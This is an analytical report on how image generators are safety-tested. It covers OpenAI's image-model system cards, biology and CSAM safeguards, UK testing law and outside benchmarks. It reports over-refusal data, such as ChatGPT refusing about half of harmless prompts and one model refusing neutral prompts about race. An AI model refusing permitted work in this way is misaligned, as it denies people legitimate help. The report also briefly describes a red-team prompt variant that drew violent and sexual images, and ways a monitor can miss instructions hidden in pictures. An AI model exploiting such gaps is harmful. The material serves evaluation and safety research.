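In both cards, OpenAI says it moved from "taxonomy-matching" to a more "outcome-based" test, which looks at the real risk of harmful output. This change could have had this effect. OpenAI doesn't define either term, but taxonomy matching presumably means checking whether a picture contains anything on a list of forbidden content, and outcome-based evaluation means checking whether the picture that reaches the user could do harm. A picture of a Halloween costume covered in fake blood might fail the first test but pass the second, while a photorealistic picture of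 a senator accepting an envelope might pass the first but fail the second.

Judging outcomes makes sense because matching a list does not by itself make a picture harmful. But it gives the grader more discretion and makes results harder to compare over time. According to the September card, OpenAI had "evaluated how harms manifest in production", so experience with real users seems to have influenced the test. OpenAI could show the effect of such changes by scoring the same pictures with the old and new graders and publishing both results.

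The next model, Images 2.6, came out two months later. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* hub lists a system card for it that covers its capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance. An unsafe-shown rate for Images 2.6 can be compared with Sunburst's 1.09% only if both models are tested with the same prompts, checks and grader.

The new features also require new kinds of test. On 4 November, OpenAI launched Images 2.6, which can make short looping animations (GIFs). A safety check applied to each frame separately could miss content that depends on movement, such as a gesture or a person being struck. Images 2.6 is also 50% faster than its predecessor, and its Flare version can make a low-quality image through the API in as little as six seconds. At that speed, 64 attempts would take less than seven minutes, so limits on repeated attempts matter more.

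### From test prompts to 4 billion images a week

Multiplying Sunburst's 1.09% by the 4 billion images that people make each week would give almost 44 million violative images. That figure would be meaningless, because ordinary users mostly ask for things like logos and birthday cards. As a rough model, the rate among all images is

a × u + (1 − a) × v,

where a is the share of images that come from requests like the test prompts, u is the unsafe-shown rate for those requests, and v is the rate for all other requests. The test estimates only u.

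If one image in 1,000 came from an adversarial request and u were 1.09%, adversarial users would get about 44,000 violative images a week. If the share were one in 10,000, they would get about 4,400. Ordinary requests could produce more than either. Even if v were only one in 100,000, they would add about 40,000 a week, or one every 15 seconds. DALL·E 3's picnic scenes showed that harmless requests can produce violative images, but a test made up entirely of adversarial prompts gives no information about v.

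The value of u also changes after release, because users invent attacks that were not in the test. In June 2026, two months after the launch of Images 2.0, the British AI security company Mindgard slightly altered a popular joke prompt and got ChatGPT to make sexualized and graphically violent pictures. In response, OpenAI added safeguards against that type of prompt. The unsafe-shown rate of 0.87% was measured on a fixed list, so it could not be used to predict how many people would copy a prompt that worked.

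OpenAI also limits its September findings to "the model and safeguard configurations evaluated". It does not say whether these match the settings in ChatGPT, the API and Codex, although the 4 billion images include those made in all three.

Monitoring after release could fill some of these gaps, but OpenAI discloses little about it outside biological misuse. OpenAI says in both cards that it has expanded its monitoring, runs several sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors, and has used feedback to retrain its safety classifier. Neither card gives the number of images the checks block in a week, the number of violations users report, or the time OpenAI takes to close a newly discovered gap.

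OpenAI has been more open about a separate tool, its CSAM image classifier. The classifier's model card, published on 16 November (OpenAI, 2026), has a section on online evaluation, which usually means testing on live traffic. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) call publishing such details "a rare move" in child safety technology.

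For images in general, OpenAI could estimate the production rate by checking a random sample of the pictures that users received. The sample would have to be large, because if one image in 100,000 is violative, a million images would contain about ten violations. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless image in 1,000 would add about 1,000 false alarms, so people would have to check the flagged images to find the real violations. This would perhaps take a small team a few days, and a million images is only one in 4,000 of those made each week.

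## Dangerous instructions in pictures: the biological and cyber tests

A random sample of a million images would almost certainly miss the rarest and most serious violation, a picture that helps someone make a biological weapon. A provider therefore has to test for this danger before release by asking the model for such pictures and judging the results. OpenAI reported no new test of this kind for GPT-4o's image feature in March 2025. It reported one for Images 2.0 in April 2026, and in September it also tested Images 2.5 on questions about cyberattacks.

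### Why pictures became a concern

An image generator that cannot produce readable text poses little risk of giving dangerous instructions, because a picture of a laboratory does not explain what to do there. Images 2.0 can look up a procedure and present it in an infographic with a lot of small, readable text. A filter that checks only written answers would miss these instructions.

A picture that shows how to do harm can be dangerous even if it contains no new information. If a chatbot refuses to write the instructions but draws them, the user still gets them. A picture may also help more than text, since a labelled diagram can show how parts fit together. Testers therefore need to measure how much a drawing adds to a written answer and whether safety checks can detect the instructions in it, as well as what the model knows.

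### No new tests in March 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tracks AI capabilities that could cause severe harm in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model counts as "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 could.

A novice here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the definition and objects that it does not specify whether the model must help 0.01% of novices or all of them. This matters for an infographic, which might give a few people enough help but be useless to most.

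When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image feature, it said the launch did not trigger additional evaluations under the framework. (It was then using an earlier version; version 2 came out three weeks later.) One argument for this decision is that OpenAI had already evaluated GPT-4o's text, vision and audio abilities in 2024, and adding image output does not teach a network any biology.

But the same addendum named instructional diagrams as a new risk. OpenAI tested whether its safety stack blocked pictures containing illicit instructions, though that test did not measure what the model could have drawn without those safeguards.

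### An expert's judgement in April 2026

To test Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts asking for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances, including biotoxins (poisons produced by living things). A bioweapons expert examined the pictures and found that in "limited cases" they were accurate enough that they might help a novice with harmful tasks.

OpenAI does not say how many prompts it used or what share of the pictures worried the expert. It mentions only one expert, so readers cannot tell how much the finding depends on who was judging. The definition of High requires giving a novice more help than the tools of 2021 did, and an accurate picture may not do that.

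A direct test would give volunteers a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. Half would use the image model and half would have only the older tools. The help that the model provides, which specialists call uplift, would be

uplift = success rate with the image model − success rate without it.

If 10% of people succeeded without the model and 20% with it, a trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Such a trial would be slow and expensive for a company that released three image models between April and November. An expert's opinion is a reasonable basis for taking precautions, but it gives little idea of how large the risk is.

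As a precaution, OpenAI set its safeguards as if Images 2.0 were High in biology. It had done the same in July 2025 for a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser and run code. According to that product's system card, *ChatGPT agent*, the company did so without "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice.

OpenAI also limited access to the riskiest mode at first. Heise's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web* reports that only Plus, Pro and Business subscribers could use thinking mode. This reduced the number of people who could have ChatGPT research an infographic, although anyone with bad intentions could subscribe.

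### The monitor and its 772 images

The main new safeguard was a version of OpenAI's biological safety policy written for images. The safety reasoning model applies this policy to everything that enters or leaves the image generator, and OpenAI also uses the model's findings when it reviews accounts for biological misuse.

To test this monitor, OpenAI assembled 772 images that "fell into this risk category". It reported that recall and precision were "comparable" to those of its similar systems for text. Its card includes no figures for the image monitor or the text systems, so readers cannot tell what share of dangerous images the monitor misses.

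The 772 images would have been enough for a fairly precise result. If all of them violated the policy and the monitor caught 90%, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, or about three if only half violated it.

The description of the set is puzzling, because precision cannot be measured on violations alone. If every image in the set broke the policy, every flag would be correct, and any monitor that flagged at least one image would have 100% precision. Either the set also contained permitted pictures about biology, or OpenAI measured precision on other images.

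The monitor's precision can also be far higher in a test than in use, where dangerous pictures are rare. A monitor that caught 90% of dangerous pictures and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones would have a precision of about 99% on a test set with equal numbers of each, but below 0.1% if only ten in a million pictures were dangerous.

The meaning of "comparable" also depends on how hard the two test sets were. A picture can contain handwriting, tiny labels or arrows that change the meaning of the words, and a set of clearly printed infographics would not test whether the monitor can read these. In April's general safety test, the image layer missed a larger share of violations in thinking mode, so the biological results would be more informative if OpenAI reported the two modes separately.

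OpenAI repeated the monitor test for Images 2.5 and again called the results comparable to those for text, but this time it did not give the number of images. Neither card mentions outside testing of the monitor. Outside testing can be useful. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how testers found a weakness in a language model's own refusals and OpenAI supplied a corrected version before release.

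### Answers drawn as pictures

In September 2026, OpenAI used a different method to assess its image models' knowledge. It gave the two Images 2.5 models existing biology and cyber tests for language models and told them to answer each question in a picture. The picture had to show a scratchpad with the model's reasoning and a final answer. OpenAI graded only the final answer, by the original test's criteria. It concluded that neither model crossed the High threshold in biology or cyber.

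The card does not name the tests or give any scores. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life science research, describes biology tests for language models that include open-ended questions about laboratory protocols and multiple-choice questions about solving problems in virology. OpenAI may have adapted other tests for Images 2.5.

OpenAI changed its position when it tested for cyber risk. In April, it had set that risk aside, arguing that image models cannot create and execute code in a way that would let attackers expand their operations. However, common software can turn a picture of code into text, which a person can then run. By September, OpenAI applied the argument only to AI self-improvement. The argument is more convincing there because AI developers can ask a language model for ordinary research code and have no reason to get it as a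 picture.

Even so, an image model was unlikely to reach High in cyber. That threshold requires a model to remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model that returns one picture per request can hardly do that, however well it answers questions. The biology threshold only requires the model to help a person, which a picture can do, so the biology result is more meaningful.

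The September test also does not overturn the expert's April finding. The expert judged whether infographics might help a novice, while the newer test graded short answers to questions written for language models. A model could therefore fall below the High threshold on the questions and still draw the kind of picture that worried the expert. The September card does not report another expert review of infographics.

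### Whether drawing hides what a model knows

A model that knows an answer can lose marks by drawing it badly. This risk is small for a single-letter answer but large for a program. If a model draws each character correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will draw a 2,000-character program without a mistake 14% of the time. An attacker could use a language model to repair the code, so a grader that penalizes small errors would underestimate how useful the picture was.

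The scratchpad may also help less than it would in text. A language model can write pages of reasoning before it answers, but a picture has room for far fewer legible words. An autoregressive model can at least finish the scratchpad first and use it to work out the answer, while a diffusion model draws both at once. OpenAI's card does not describe how the Images 2.5 models generate images.

Grading only the final answer also loses information, because a picture with a useful diagram and a wrong conclusion would get no credit even though a person might learn a lot from it. Refusals could lower the scores further if the model's safety training was active during the test, and OpenAI does not mention using a version without it.

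The test could also overstate the danger, since a model that answers questions correctly may still be unable to guide a novice through practical work. But most of the likely errors would understate it, so a result just below the threshold would be much less reassuring than one far below it. Without the scores, readers cannot tell how far below the threshold OpenAI's result was.

OpenAI could measure how much drawing errors lower the score by giving the model correct answers and asking it to copy them into pictures. If the grader accepted 95% of the copies, bad drawing would explain little of a low score. OpenAI could also have a language model reason through the questions first, as in thinking mode, because that is closer to what a subscriber can use.

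In that arrangement, the image model's own knowledge matters less. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three language models in the family, released in July, as High in both biology and cyber. If such a model does the research and the image model only draws the result, the picture can contain expert knowledge that the image model lacks. This is a good reason to keep the biological safeguards, as OpenAI did for Images 2.5 despite the test results. The same reasoning applies to cyber, but the card describes no image-specific policy there.

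Google cleared an image model because a language model had stayed below the thresholds. OpenAI could not use this shortcut because it already treated its own language models as High.

The September results do not cover Images 2.6, which OpenAI released two months later. Its animations can show a hand movement that is hard to describe in writing, so questions designed for text are even less suited to measuring what the animations add.

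### The cost to biology teaching

OpenAI advertises Images 2.5 as better at the accuracy and layout of infographics. That improvement is useful to a biology teacher, but it could also help a novice with bad intentions. A diagram of how a virus enters a cell, or a poster warning about toxins in home-canned food, uses many of the same terms as material that the policy forbids, so a cautious monitor will block some harmless pictures of this kind.

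Neither card gives an over-refusal rate for biology, and anecdotes are a poor substitute for one. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Rasmussen (2026) captioned an illustration "handcrafted due to guardrailing", which suggests that an AI tool had refused to make the picture. But the article is satirical, and she does not name the tool.

A rough calculation shows how much harm the policy would have to prevent to be worthwhile. Suppose people ask for 10 million biology pictures a week, one in 400 of all the images made with OpenAI's models, and the monitor wrongly blocks 1% of them, or 100,000 a week. If each refusal wastes five minutes of someone's time, the total is about 430,000 hours a year, or roughly 50 years of human life. The policy would make up for this by preventing one early death a year on average, for instance by lowering the yearly chance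 of an attack that kills 10,000 people by one in 10,000.

That is a small reduction, so precaution is easy to defend even with a fairly high rate of wrongful refusals. But the policy may not achieve it. If an attacker can get the same instructions from another program or a library, blocking the picture prevents very little and still denies the teacher the diagram.

OpenAI could block fewer legitimate images without weakening the monitor for everyone. Its addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6 lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards, which presumably means giving vetted users more freedom. A similar arrangement for images could help university departments, but it would be less practical for a school pupil who needs a labelled diagram of a cell by the next morning. Such users need a monitor that makes fewer mistakes on ordinary biology. OpenAI could show progress by testing the monitor on a few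 thousand textbook diagrams and publishing the share it blocks.

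## Sexual images of children: testing when the test material is illegal

OpenAI tested whether Images 2.0 could draw dangerous biological instructions by asking the model for them and showing the results to an expert. A developer can't do the same with CSAM, because the tester would create an illegal image if the safeguards failed. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes red teaming with such material as illegal in the United States, "even simulated". Developers therefore rely on indirect tests, which give some evidence about whether a model would produce CSAM but cannot show how often a determined user would succeed.

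### What a developer can test lawfully

The earliest safeguard is to remove CSAM from the training data. OpenAI does this so that its models do not learn to produce it, and reports confirmed material to the authorities. Removal can't guarantee that a model will be unable to produce CSAM, because image models combine things they have learned separately. A model can draw a giraffe in a bathtub without having seen a picture of one. Similarly, a model trained on sexual pictures of adults and ordinary pictures of children might be able to combine the two.

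Developers can test the two parts separately. A tester can ask for sexual pictures of adults and count how often the system provides them. A model that never draws nudity can't draw a nude child, so a developer that prohibits all sexual images can lawfully measure how well that rule holds. In September 2026, 0.52% of OpenAI's sexual test prompts led to a violative image from Images 2.5 Sunburst, which is weak but useful evidence about children too. However, a picture can sexualize a child through pose or clothing, without nudity. A provider that allows nude pictures of adults also loses most of this evidence, because its safeguards then depend on telling adults from children.

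Where the law allows such written requests, a developer could also disconnect the image generator, so that no picture could result, and send forbidden requests to the chat model and the prompt layer. This would measure how often the system refuses, but not what the generator would have drawn when the system failed to refuse.

### Known pictures and new ones

For pictures that users upload, the standard check is perceptual hash matching. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, explains that the software turns each picture into a digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known CSAM. Resizing or compressing a picture changes its hash only slightly, so the software looks for close matches as well as exact ones:

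match if distance(hash of upload, hash of known image) ≤ threshold.

Hive's commercial service, built with Thorn, returns this distance with each match, according to its documentation, *CSAM Detection*. A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated pictures.

A provider needs the matching software and a list of hashes. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009, is the dominant software. NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, supply lists, and NCMEC also has one for AI-generated material. But a picture a chatbot has just made is not on any list, so hash matching is of little use for checking a model's own output.

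Classifiers fill this gap by estimating whether a new picture is CSAM. OpenAI ran Thorn's classifier on both the uploads and the finished pictures of GPT-4o's image feature. Hive says its version converts each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes it, then permanently deletes the picture and calculates a score between 0 and 1 from the embedding. Google's Content Safety API instead gives pictures a higher priority for human review the more likely they are to be CSAM.

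*Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways developers build these classifiers. They either train a classifier on confirmed abuse images held by organisations such as NCMEC, or combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, which avoids the need for illegal training material. A classifier trained on real CSAM can recognise abuse when the child's face is hidden or there is no explicit nudity, cases the combined method can miss.

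The combined method also loses recall because both detectors have to be right, whereas in a safety stack any one check can stop a picture. If each detector catches 95% of what it should and their errors are independent, together they catch about 90% (0.95 × 0.95). Lawful tests may not reveal the full loss. A developer can test the nudity detector on adults and the age estimator on clothed children, but neither test includes the pictures that the combination has to find.

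Some general-purpose filters do not check images for sexual content involving minors. OpenAI's Moderation API, which other companies use to screen content, has a category for such content, but the category covers only text. OpenAI tells developers that the API is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection.

### OpenAI's test on photographs of children

At launch, OpenAI didn't allow GPT-4o to edit realistic photographs of children. To enforce the ban, OpenAI needed a classifier that recognized children in uploaded images. The classifier doesn't detect sexual content, so OpenAI could test it without using child sexual abuse material.

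The test set had close to 4,000 images of adults and children, some photorealistic and some not. OpenAI reported a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.80 for photorealistic children, and 0.776 and 0.80 for photorealistic adults. These scores give approximate counts:

| | Test images | Labelled correctly | Missed | Other images wrongly given this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 1,080 | 33 | 270 |
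| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 713 | 206 | 178 |

The classifier missed about 33 of the 1,113 images of children (1,113 × (1 − 0.97)). It labelled 1,350 images as children (1,080 ÷ 0.80), so about 270 of those labels were wrong.

Most of the 270 were adults, and the rest were non-photorealistic pictures, such as drawings. The classifier labeled 99% of photorealistic people as either adults or children, so it can have overlooked only about 20 people. It must therefore have labeled as children at least 186 of the 206 adults it did not label as adults, or about one in five of all the adults in the test.

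OpenAI deliberately tuned the classifier to label borderline cases as children. If it mistakes an adult for a child, the photograph can't be edited. If it mistakes a child for an adult, the child loses one layer of protection. The classifier made about six mistakes of the first kind for each one of the second, which is easy to defend because the second could contribute to a sexual image of a child, even though other checks still apply. OpenAI presumably included many young-looking adults in the test, since a product that refused to edit one in five ordinary portraits of adults would frustrate many people.

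The precision of 0.80 also depends on the mix of images. Children made up about 28% of the test set, but their share of real uploads could be much lower. If s is the share of uploads that show a photorealistic child, r is recall and f is the share of other images that the classifier wrongly labels as children, then

precision = (s × r) ÷ (s × r + (1 − s) × f).

In the test, f was about 270 out of 2,890, or 9.3%. With the same recall and the same rate of false alarms, precision would fall as follows:

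| Share of uploads showing a child | Precision |
|---|---|
| 28%, as in the test | 80% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 5% | 35% |
| 1% | just under 10% |

The classifier would be no worse at finding children in the last row than in the first. Out of a million uploads, 10,000 of them showing children, it would miss about 300 of those and wrongly flag more than 90,000 others. The number of false alarms also depends on what people upload. In the test, the classifier mislabelled about one in five adults as children but only about 4% of non-photorealistic pictures, so a service where people mostly upload selfies would have more false alarms than one where they mostly upload drawings.

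### The first model card for a CSAM classifier

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier designed to detect CSAM, including AI-generated material, and made it free for vetted organisations (*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). NCMEC helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on data from past cases, under controlled access. This arrangement allows a detector to be tested lawfully on real abuse images, but it does not permit a developer to test what an image generator will produce.

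Rodriguez and colleagues report from the model card that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed 39% of the images in the first group and 10% to 16% in the others, so an image tagged as showing a Black child was two and a half to four times as likely to go undetected. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because even with only 100 images of Black children, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, less than half the difference.

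The cause isn't clear from the figures. The training data may have included too few Black children, or the pictures in that group may have differed in age or image quality. Lowering the threshold for every picture would catch more of the missed images but also send more harmless ones to human reviewers. Rodriguez and colleagues expect similar gaps in competing classifiers, whose makers publish no comparable figures.

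ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety software, built the classifier into its review tool at launch. Its founding president, Camille François, co-wrote the article by Rodriguez and colleagues, so much of the early praise for the model card came from people connected to a launch partner.

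OpenAI also compared the new classifier with its existing tool on pictures that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimate that the new one would flag 48% fewer images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 250 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 to find the same 250, raising precision from 25% to 48%. OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse describes the same result. Reviewers would see fewer non-abusive pictures, but the comparison does not show how much abuse both tools missed.

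Three early users reported results that sound comparable but measure different things:

- At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This is a form of precision, though some of the other 28% may have been known CSAM.
- At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This depends on the company's rules for banning people as well as on the classifier.
- SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children, which is recall for one kind of material.

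### Why vendors published so little

Seven months before OpenAI's model card, François and colleagues wrote that nobody could say how well child-safety algorithms worked. They counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM, and Thorn's and Google's accounted for most of the use that platforms had disclosed. Safety engineers choosing between them usually could not find out whether a product was trained on real CSAM or combined nudity and age detection, let alone how often it missed AI-generated images. François and colleagues reported that, in their experience, organisations routinely gave up on such tools because they could not evaluate them.

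Part of the explanation is that the makers of CSAM classifiers faced little commercial pressure to publish test results. Most AI developers publish theirs because customers compare models before choosing one, but the market for these classifiers had few sellers, few buyers and high switching costs. Rodriguez and colleagues add that companies fear criticism and legal liability. If a company publishes a recall of 61.3%, journalists and lawyers can use the number against it, while a competitor with a worse classifier can avoid this by publishing nothing.

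Vendors can also argue that offenders would exploit published weaknesses. François and colleagues reply that offenders look for weaknesses anyway, and that a platform can protect itself with several layers of checks. Their reply is convincing for overall recall, which is of almost no use to an offender, but less convincing for a detailed list of the kinds of picture a classifier misses. A vendor could publish the overall figures and give the details only to vetted customers.

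The practical obstacle is the lack of a shared test. Each company has different data, and outside researchers cannot legally collect CSAM to compare the companies' products. François and colleagues propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC or the IWF keep a secure test set. Developers would submit their classifiers and receive scores broken down by type of content and by group, without seeing the images. OpenAI also calls for independent benchmarking in its model card, and ROOST has begun researching the accuracy of detection tools.

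### What the counts measure

IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. This counts only material they found, and the true total is unknown. The figure also can't be compared with estimates of how many sexualized images of children Grok made, because a picture can sexualize a child without showing abuse. Safer by Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026) says AI-generated material is still a small share of all CSAM.

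American figures are easier to misread. NCMEC counts reports that companies label as related to AI, and Amazon supplied so many of them that the total was misleading. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argues that the true volume of AI-generated CSAM in these reports may be "a mere fraction" of what Congress and regulators believed. OpenAI came a distant second, with 75,000 reports in the same period, but its count includes users' uploads and requests as well as images made by ChatGPT. A user who uploads an old abuse photograph and asks for a description of it, which OpenAI says has happened, would add to the total even if the system blocked the request.

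Better detection can also raise the number of reports even when the amount of abuse material has not changed. OpenAI now gives its classifier away, so a rise in reports in 2027 could partly reflect more companies looking for such material.

Companies are also trying to separate AI-generated material from photographs. In August 2026, Google announced a system that identifies and tags AI-generated material (Brooks, 2026, *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM*), and OpenAI's classifier has a signal for the same purpose. Such tags could help investigators prioritize photographs of children who may still be in danger. But an AI-generated picture can also have a real victim, since some offenders alter innocent photographs of real children.

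### Legal permission to test a generator

British law created the same difficulty for testers as American law. Anyone who checked whether an AI product could make abuse images risked committing an offence if it did (IWF, 2025). On 12 November 2025, the British government proposed a defence for authorised testers, who could examine models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says the technology secretary and the home secretary could designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as authorised testers. The plan also covered tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate imagery, according to *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter from the Home Office minister Lord Hanson (2025).

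The bill already let ministers authorise tests to investigate AI tools built to make child abuse images. A UK government policy paper explains that the new clause widened this power, so that regulations could give authorised people a defence to the relevant offences. The government's reason was that, without testing, developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail". The defence depends on these regulations, which also have to set practical conditions, such as who may see the images and how long a tester may keep them.

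The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but only certain provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). By default, each remaining part of the Act starts on a date that ministers set. Before anyone can rely on the testing defence, ministers have to bring the power into force, make the regulations and authorise the tester. It is unclear whether they have done so, so a developer can't assume that the Act already protects its staff.

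Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a separate offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool intended for making child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence did not take effect when the bill became law. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, it is aimed at models optimised for this purpose, not at general chatbots. However, it could affect a tester who retrains a model to see how easily an offender could do so, because the tester would be adapting a tool for the forbidden purpose.

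Section 72 has its own defence for people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but they have to prove that this was their purpose. The defence covers only the offence concerning the tool, not offences concerning any pictures the tool makes. A company's lawyers would probably prefer authorisation in advance.

In the United States, OpenAI has supported a New York bill, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, which it says would give clear legal protection to companies that work to detect and reduce harmful AI-generated content. Such a law could remove the risk of prosecution under New York law, but a state cannot grant a defence to a federal charge, so testers would also need federal permission to be fully protected.

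An authorised test need not produce many illegal images. The tester could send requests one at a time and stop at the first confirmed failure. This would prove that the safeguards can fail and create only one illegal image, but it would give only a rough idea of how often they fail. If the first failure came on the 200th request, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 54 to one in 7,900. A run of 3,000 requests without a failure would be more useful. It would show that the failure rate for requests of that kind is probably no more than one in 1,000, and the tester would not have created any illegal images.

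## Benchmarks built by outside researchers

Testing for CSAM needs legal authorisation, but outside researchers can test for most other kinds of harmful image with an ordinary account. Their benchmarks use a shared set of prompts to test rival companies' systems, whereas OpenAI's safety tests compare only its own models. But outsiders can't see a company's internal grader or which check stopped a request, so they must supply their own definition of harm and their own judges.

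Five benchmarks published between January 2025 and November 2026 cover the main kinds of failure. *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests toxicity, fairness and privacy. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests over-refusal. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests models that both read and draw images, comparing single prompts with image editing and four-turn conversations. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests requests for pictures that are harmful because of how people can use them, such as forged records. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces EditSafetyBench, which tests edits to uploaded pictures.

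| Benchmark | Test items | Harm categories | Systems | Judge of the images | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2ISafety, Li and colleagues | 2,669 prompts | 44, in 12 groups | 12 diffusion models and 3 unified ones, all open | ImageGuard, a model trained for the task | F1 of 0.78 for toxicity, 0.88 for privacy, 0.87 for fairness |
| OVERT, Cheng and colleagues | 4,600 harmless and 1,785 harmful prompts | 9 | DALL·E 3 (API and ChatGPT), Imagen 3, FLUX1.1 Pro, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | majority vote of three models | over 92% of "harmless" labels on prompts correct in every category |
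| UniSAFE, Lee and colleagues | 6,802 scenarios | 7 for images, 9 for text | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and 13 open models | average of three models | correlation of 0.96 |
| FVH-Bench, Zhu and colleagues | 669 prompts | 10 | 11 image generators, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 | average of three models | correlations of 0.89 to 0.94 |
| EditSafetyBench, Yang and colleagues | 5,940 pairs of picture and instruction | 11 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, GPT Image 1 mini, and Alibaba's Qwen online and as a bare model | none; only the decision to edit or refuse counts | not applicable |

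### The same model in two places

Cheng and colleagues wanted harmless prompts that a system might refuse, so they had a language model turn questions that chatbots tend to refuse into requests for pictures. One example is a request for James Bond's driving record, which sounds private but belongs to a fictional character. They then kept the prompts that Chameleon, an open model, often refused. The results therefore show how systems treat borderline requests, but are weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet a refusal.

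DALL·E 3 refused 18.5% of the harmless prompts through the API and 51.7% in ChatGPT. On prompts about private individuals, it refused 7.5% through the API and 88% in ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was safer on the harmful prompts, refusing or drawing something harmless 82.5% of the time, compared with 67.4% for the API.

Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI set stricter filters for the general public. The chat model's own refusals may also be responsible. Neither figure quite matches ordinary use, because the researchers told DALL·E 3 not to rewrite their prompts, and rewriting was one of its safeguards.

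In UniSAFE's API tests, whenever GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 refused to make a picture, it was because the system blocked the request. Neither model declined in words, as a chatbot often does. Testing through the API can therefore miss refusals by the chat model, which OpenAI calls its first line of defence.

Testing a model on its own misses any safeguards added by the online service that uses it. Yang and colleagues ran the open version of Qwen's editing model on their own computers, and it carried out all 5,940 requested edits. Alibaba's online service, built on the same model, blocked 6.8% of them.

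The API and the product sometimes behave the same way. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes, found that Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, and its researchers saw the same behaviour in the interactive version. But only a test of the product can confirm that the two match, and such tests are slow. Cheng and colleagues checked ChatGPT's replies by hand and halved the number of harmless prompts per category. The non-profit Common Sense Media also tested the product directly in its review of Grok.

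### Refusals that follow the subject

Nano Banana 2 refused some neutral requests in IMPLICIT-Bench, such as one about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people. It returned no picture for 44% of prompts about race and 30% of those about religion. In FVH-Bench, where every request had a harmful purpose, it refused only 3%. GPT Image 2 showed the opposite pattern, returning no picture for 0.3% of the stereotype prompts in IMPLICIT-Bench and refusing 5.4% of the harmful requests in FVH-Bench.

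The two benchmarks differ in many ways, but their results suggest that Nano Banana 2 refuses prompts that mention an ethnic group more readily than prompts that describe a plan to deceive someone. Gemini had a similar fault in 2024. The refusals also distort comparisons of bias, because the model's average score leaves out the prompts it refused.

Counting refusals takes some guesswork. According to *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026), Nano Banana's API had no error code for filtered content. The researchers checked by hand and found that it returned "unknown" for prompts that other models had refused, so they counted that code as a refusal. Any technical fault that returned the same code would also be counted, making the model look more cautious than it is.

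### When a weak model looks safe

In T2ISafety, the share of safe images generated from toxic prompts ranged from 36% for the unified model Vila-u to 83% for SDXL, an open diffusion model. On privacy, which covers public figures, identity documents and intellectual property, the range was 34% to 74%. The unified models Show-o and LlamaGen had the two best privacy scores but did not stand out on toxicity.

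Some open models may score well on privacy because they are bad at drawing recognisable people. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* for Bagel, an open model that scored best on privacy in their tests. If so, a developer who improved such a model's drawing could make it less safe without changing its safeguards.

In UniSAFE, the open model OmniGen2 gave a harmful result for 56% of single prompts but only 17% of four-turn conversations meant to produce the same pictures. The rate was probably lower in conversations because the model failed to follow the instructions across turns.

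Lee and colleagues conclude that better models are riskier, and report a correlation of 0.53 between drawing ability and harmful images. But the correlation across the four models they list beside that value is −0.28. The reported value may include other models, but four or so models are too few to show whether better models are riskier.

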